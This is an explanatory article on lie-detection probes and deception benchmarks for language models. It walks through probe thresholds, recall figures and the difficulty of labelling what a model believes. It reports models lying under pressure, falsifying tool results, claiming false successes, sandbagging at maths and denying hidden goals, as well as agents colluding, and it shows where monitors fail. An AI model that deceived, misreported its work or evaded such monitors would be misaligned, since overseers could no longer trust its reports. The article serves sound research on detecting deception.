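Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and w·h measures how far h lies along it. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for the deceptive examples minus the average for the honest ones.

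Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and they average (3, 1) in the deceptive examples and (1, 2) in the honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives w = (2, −1). Two tokens with activations (2, 1) and (3, 2) then score 3 and 4, so a message made up of them scores the average, 3.5. If the threshold is set at 3.2 because only 1% of honest messages score above it, the probe flags this message.

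### The 2025 probe and its threshold

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive, and left out the end of each statement. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which uses the same method, explains that the difference between the two versions should then capture the model's "intent" to continue truthfully or deceptively. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using activations from layer 22.

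The tests used fictional scenarios. In one, which Smith and colleagues describe, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives the model a chance to lie.

The 2025 paper reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a whole message by averaging its token scores. When they set the threshold using whole messages, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Recall falls only when the threshold rises, so the original threshold was too low and must have flagged more than 1% of the honest messages.

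For a detector that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest messages, about 79% of flagged messages would be lies if 5% of all messages were lies, and about 43% if 1% were. These figures assume that honest messages in actual use score like the ones used to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set it using answers to general instructions, and honest haggling over a flat might score higher.

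A small change in a probe's threshold can greatly change how many deceptive runs it catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on agents that use tools and sometimes falsify what they report. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, but only 18.9% at 1%. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one in about a third of honest 20-turn runs.

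### Liars' Bench and other kinds of lie

A probe trained on one kind of lie may miss others. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues' *Liars' Bench* (2025) tests this by sorting lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the contradicted belief is about. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors, including the 2025 probe, performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Moustafa and colleagues trained new probes and tested them in four of the benchmark's settings. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic probe about two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

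| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other examples | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that honest answers usually scored higher than lies. *Liars' Bench* had found the same reversal with another model. Swapping the verdicts would correct the results in this setting but ruin them for lies about the model itself, so a user would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

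The last column shows that the activations contain information separating the two groups in every setting. The direction that separates them differs from one kind of lie to another. These figures are optimistic, though, because a probe trained and tested on one setting may learn other differences between the groups, such as the wording of the questions.

What a probe detects also depends more on its training examples than on its name. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and notes that some presented as deception probes were effectively trained to detect lies. Such a probe might well miss the seller who deceives by truthfully praising the floor's shine.

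### Results on newer models

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 openly available models, which they instructed or pressured to lie about trivia. All four detectors did better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming at maths, and to deny it. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest messages that a detector passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The 2025 method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

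*Telling FIBS* reports better results on most of the same trained models. Its probes were trained on about 163,000 labelled transcripts, and the most complex ones combine activations from several layers and many tokens. In one test, two models give the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them has, so the messages alone can't separate them, as with the two sellers. The probe detected 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

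This is the strongest evidence so far that internal states can be used to separate cases that messages can't. But the AUROC varied from 0.63 to 0.997 across eight trained models. In this test, the probe had no overall advantage over a much simpler measure, the probability the model assigned to admitting the lie rather than denying it. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the simpler measure.

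One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the system told the model that the user was on the free tier, where it behaves normally, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials. The paper suggests that the model might not "believe" it has the goal in that context, in which case the denials weren't lies and the probe was right not to flag them. Otherwise, the probe missed nearly all of the lies. Its score can't show which explanation is correct.

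*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) fits a probe to the activations behind each agent's public messages and scores every agent in the group. The training labels mark agents as colluding or honest. A colluding agent can make true statements, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a lie.

### The problem of labelling beliefs

Measuring a probe's recall requires knowing what the model believed and intended. But if researchers had a reliable way to find that out, they could use it as the detector. Several of Smith and colleagues' examples show how a label can be incorrect.

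In a scenario from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was secure, and also described the agent's rigid posture and calm face, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but if the model was writing fiction, it didn't intend anyone to believe the statement.

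A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity unless they gave it convincing evidence against it or used prompts close to a jailbreak. Gemini's claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says elsewhere, so it would count as a lie under a simple labelling rule, but within that conversation it may have been an honest error. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

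Finally, a model may give a false answer without trying to make anyone believe it. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice could just be reacting to the name.

*Telling FIBS* avoids the question of intention by looking for a "knowing falsehood". A response by model M contains one if it asserts some statement s that M believes is false, written Bel_M(¬s | C), where C is everything that came before the response. This leaves out vague answers of the kind that Milkowski and Weninger found most often in Among Us. Any one of three kinds of evidence is enough to establish a belief:

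- The context clearly supports it, for example because a tool has just reported it.
- The model states it when researchers remove the pressure or incentive to say the opposite.
- The model performed well in training that it could not have done well in without learning it.

None of these is conclusive. A model may receive a tool's report without taking it in. Removing the pressure may also change the belief, as the Qwen example suggests. Smith and colleagues argue that even after training designed to instil a belief, researchers have to test whether the model holds it, using the same methods as for any other belief.

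In one of the better checks, Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that the user is a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form of "I went", which used the information it denied having. On unfamiliar questions like this, their models acted on the trained gender 60% of the time in one version and 78% in a newer one.

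Even so, a test built this way can include only lies for which there is some evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that proving what the model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so their test may leave out the lies that are hardest to catch.

Belief may also be harder to establish in language models than in animals. Smith and colleagues point out that we can often guess what an animal wants, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the wants and the beliefs are uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's words are its only actions, so no separate behaviour can show which of two contradictory statements it believes.

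### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes state there that the answer will be false. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as generally clear evidence of deception. But if researchers use only these statements to label answers as deceptive, they count any deception that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning as honest, and can't find out whether a detector would catch it.

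The best detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests was a language model that read the models' written reasoning. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence, and *Telling FIBS* calls it fragile.

### DecepEval's use of stated facts

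Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate deception from inability in *DECEPEVAL* by giving the agent the relevant facts and observing how it uses them. In one example, a tool reports that a requested file doesn't exist. The agent can't download the file, but it can still say so. If it instead reports a successful download, it contradicts the information it was given, and a judge classifies the run as deceptive.

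The benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. For model M under condition c, with c₀ as the neutral version,

p(M, c) = deceptive runs / all runs, and Δp = p(M, c) − p(M, c₀)

The pairs help because a model that lacks an ability should fail in both versions. In long tasks, the deception rate of GPT 5.6-Sol rose from 1.5% to 47.8%, and that of Grok 4.5 rose from 3.1% to 99.6%.

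DecepEval gives every agent the relevant fact, like showing every seller of the flat the laminate invoice, to try to exclude honest mistakes. This works only if the agent still takes that fact into account when it answers. Claude Opus 5 had a deception rate of 58.3% in long tasks even in the neutral version. Some of these cases may be lies, but an agent can also lose track of an early fact in a long record. Subtracting the neutral rate removes such errors only if they are equally common in both versions, and a tight deadline could make them more common.

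The judge also has to infer intention from behaviour. In one scenario, a department tells the agent to keep an earlier conclusion even though new evidence contradicts it. An agent that complies may be trying to mislead the reader, or it may have taken the demand as an instruction about what the report should say.

The judge is a language model, Claude Fable 5. It agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97 of 100 runs, which shows that people read the records much as the judge does. But neither the judge nor the reviewers could see the agent's beliefs.

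DecepEval is therefore better suited to comparing how often models misreport known facts than to checking a message from an unfamiliar agent. A buyer who receives "the floor is solid oak" from such an agent doesn't know what the agent's tools returned.

### What is formal about a probe

A trained probe's score is simple arithmetic, and researchers can measure its error rates on labelled examples. The threshold for flagging a message also comes with a limited statistical guarantee. If it lets through 99% of a large sample of honest messages, it should flag about 1% of new honest messages from the same source. This guarantee is weaker than soundness and doesn't carry over to messages of a different kind.

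No theorem links the direction w to belief. In the logic BIC, an agent can't believe both that the floor is oak and that it isn't, so the two statements can't both be lies. But the probe's formula allows it to flag both.

A model may encode deception in more than one direction. *Caught in the Act* fitted a probe, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this until no useful direction remained. It found about 20 directions that encode deception in one model and nearly 100 in others.

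Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that deception has no common internal sign. A chess program may often move one piece to open an attack by another without any component that represents this tactic, because each such move can come from an ordinary search for good moves. Similarly, a language model might regularly deceive people through calculations unrelated to one another. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of belief could still apply to such a model, but a probe would have no consistent signal to detect.

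### Who can use a probe

To run a probe on the speaker itself, an observer needs access to the speaker's activations. The model's developer has this access, and anyone with suitable hardware can get it if the weights are public. An agent negotiating with another firm's agent usually receives only text.

Someone without access to a model's activations can instead have a second model read its transcripts and probe the second model's activations. *AgentDecept* did this with transcripts from Google's Gemini and an openly available model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, so this method can help find false reports that a careful reader could recognise from the transcript, but GLM's activations don't reveal what Gemini believed.

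The firm that runs the seller's agent could probe it directly and send the buyer the score, but the buyer would then have to trust the firm to report that score honestly.
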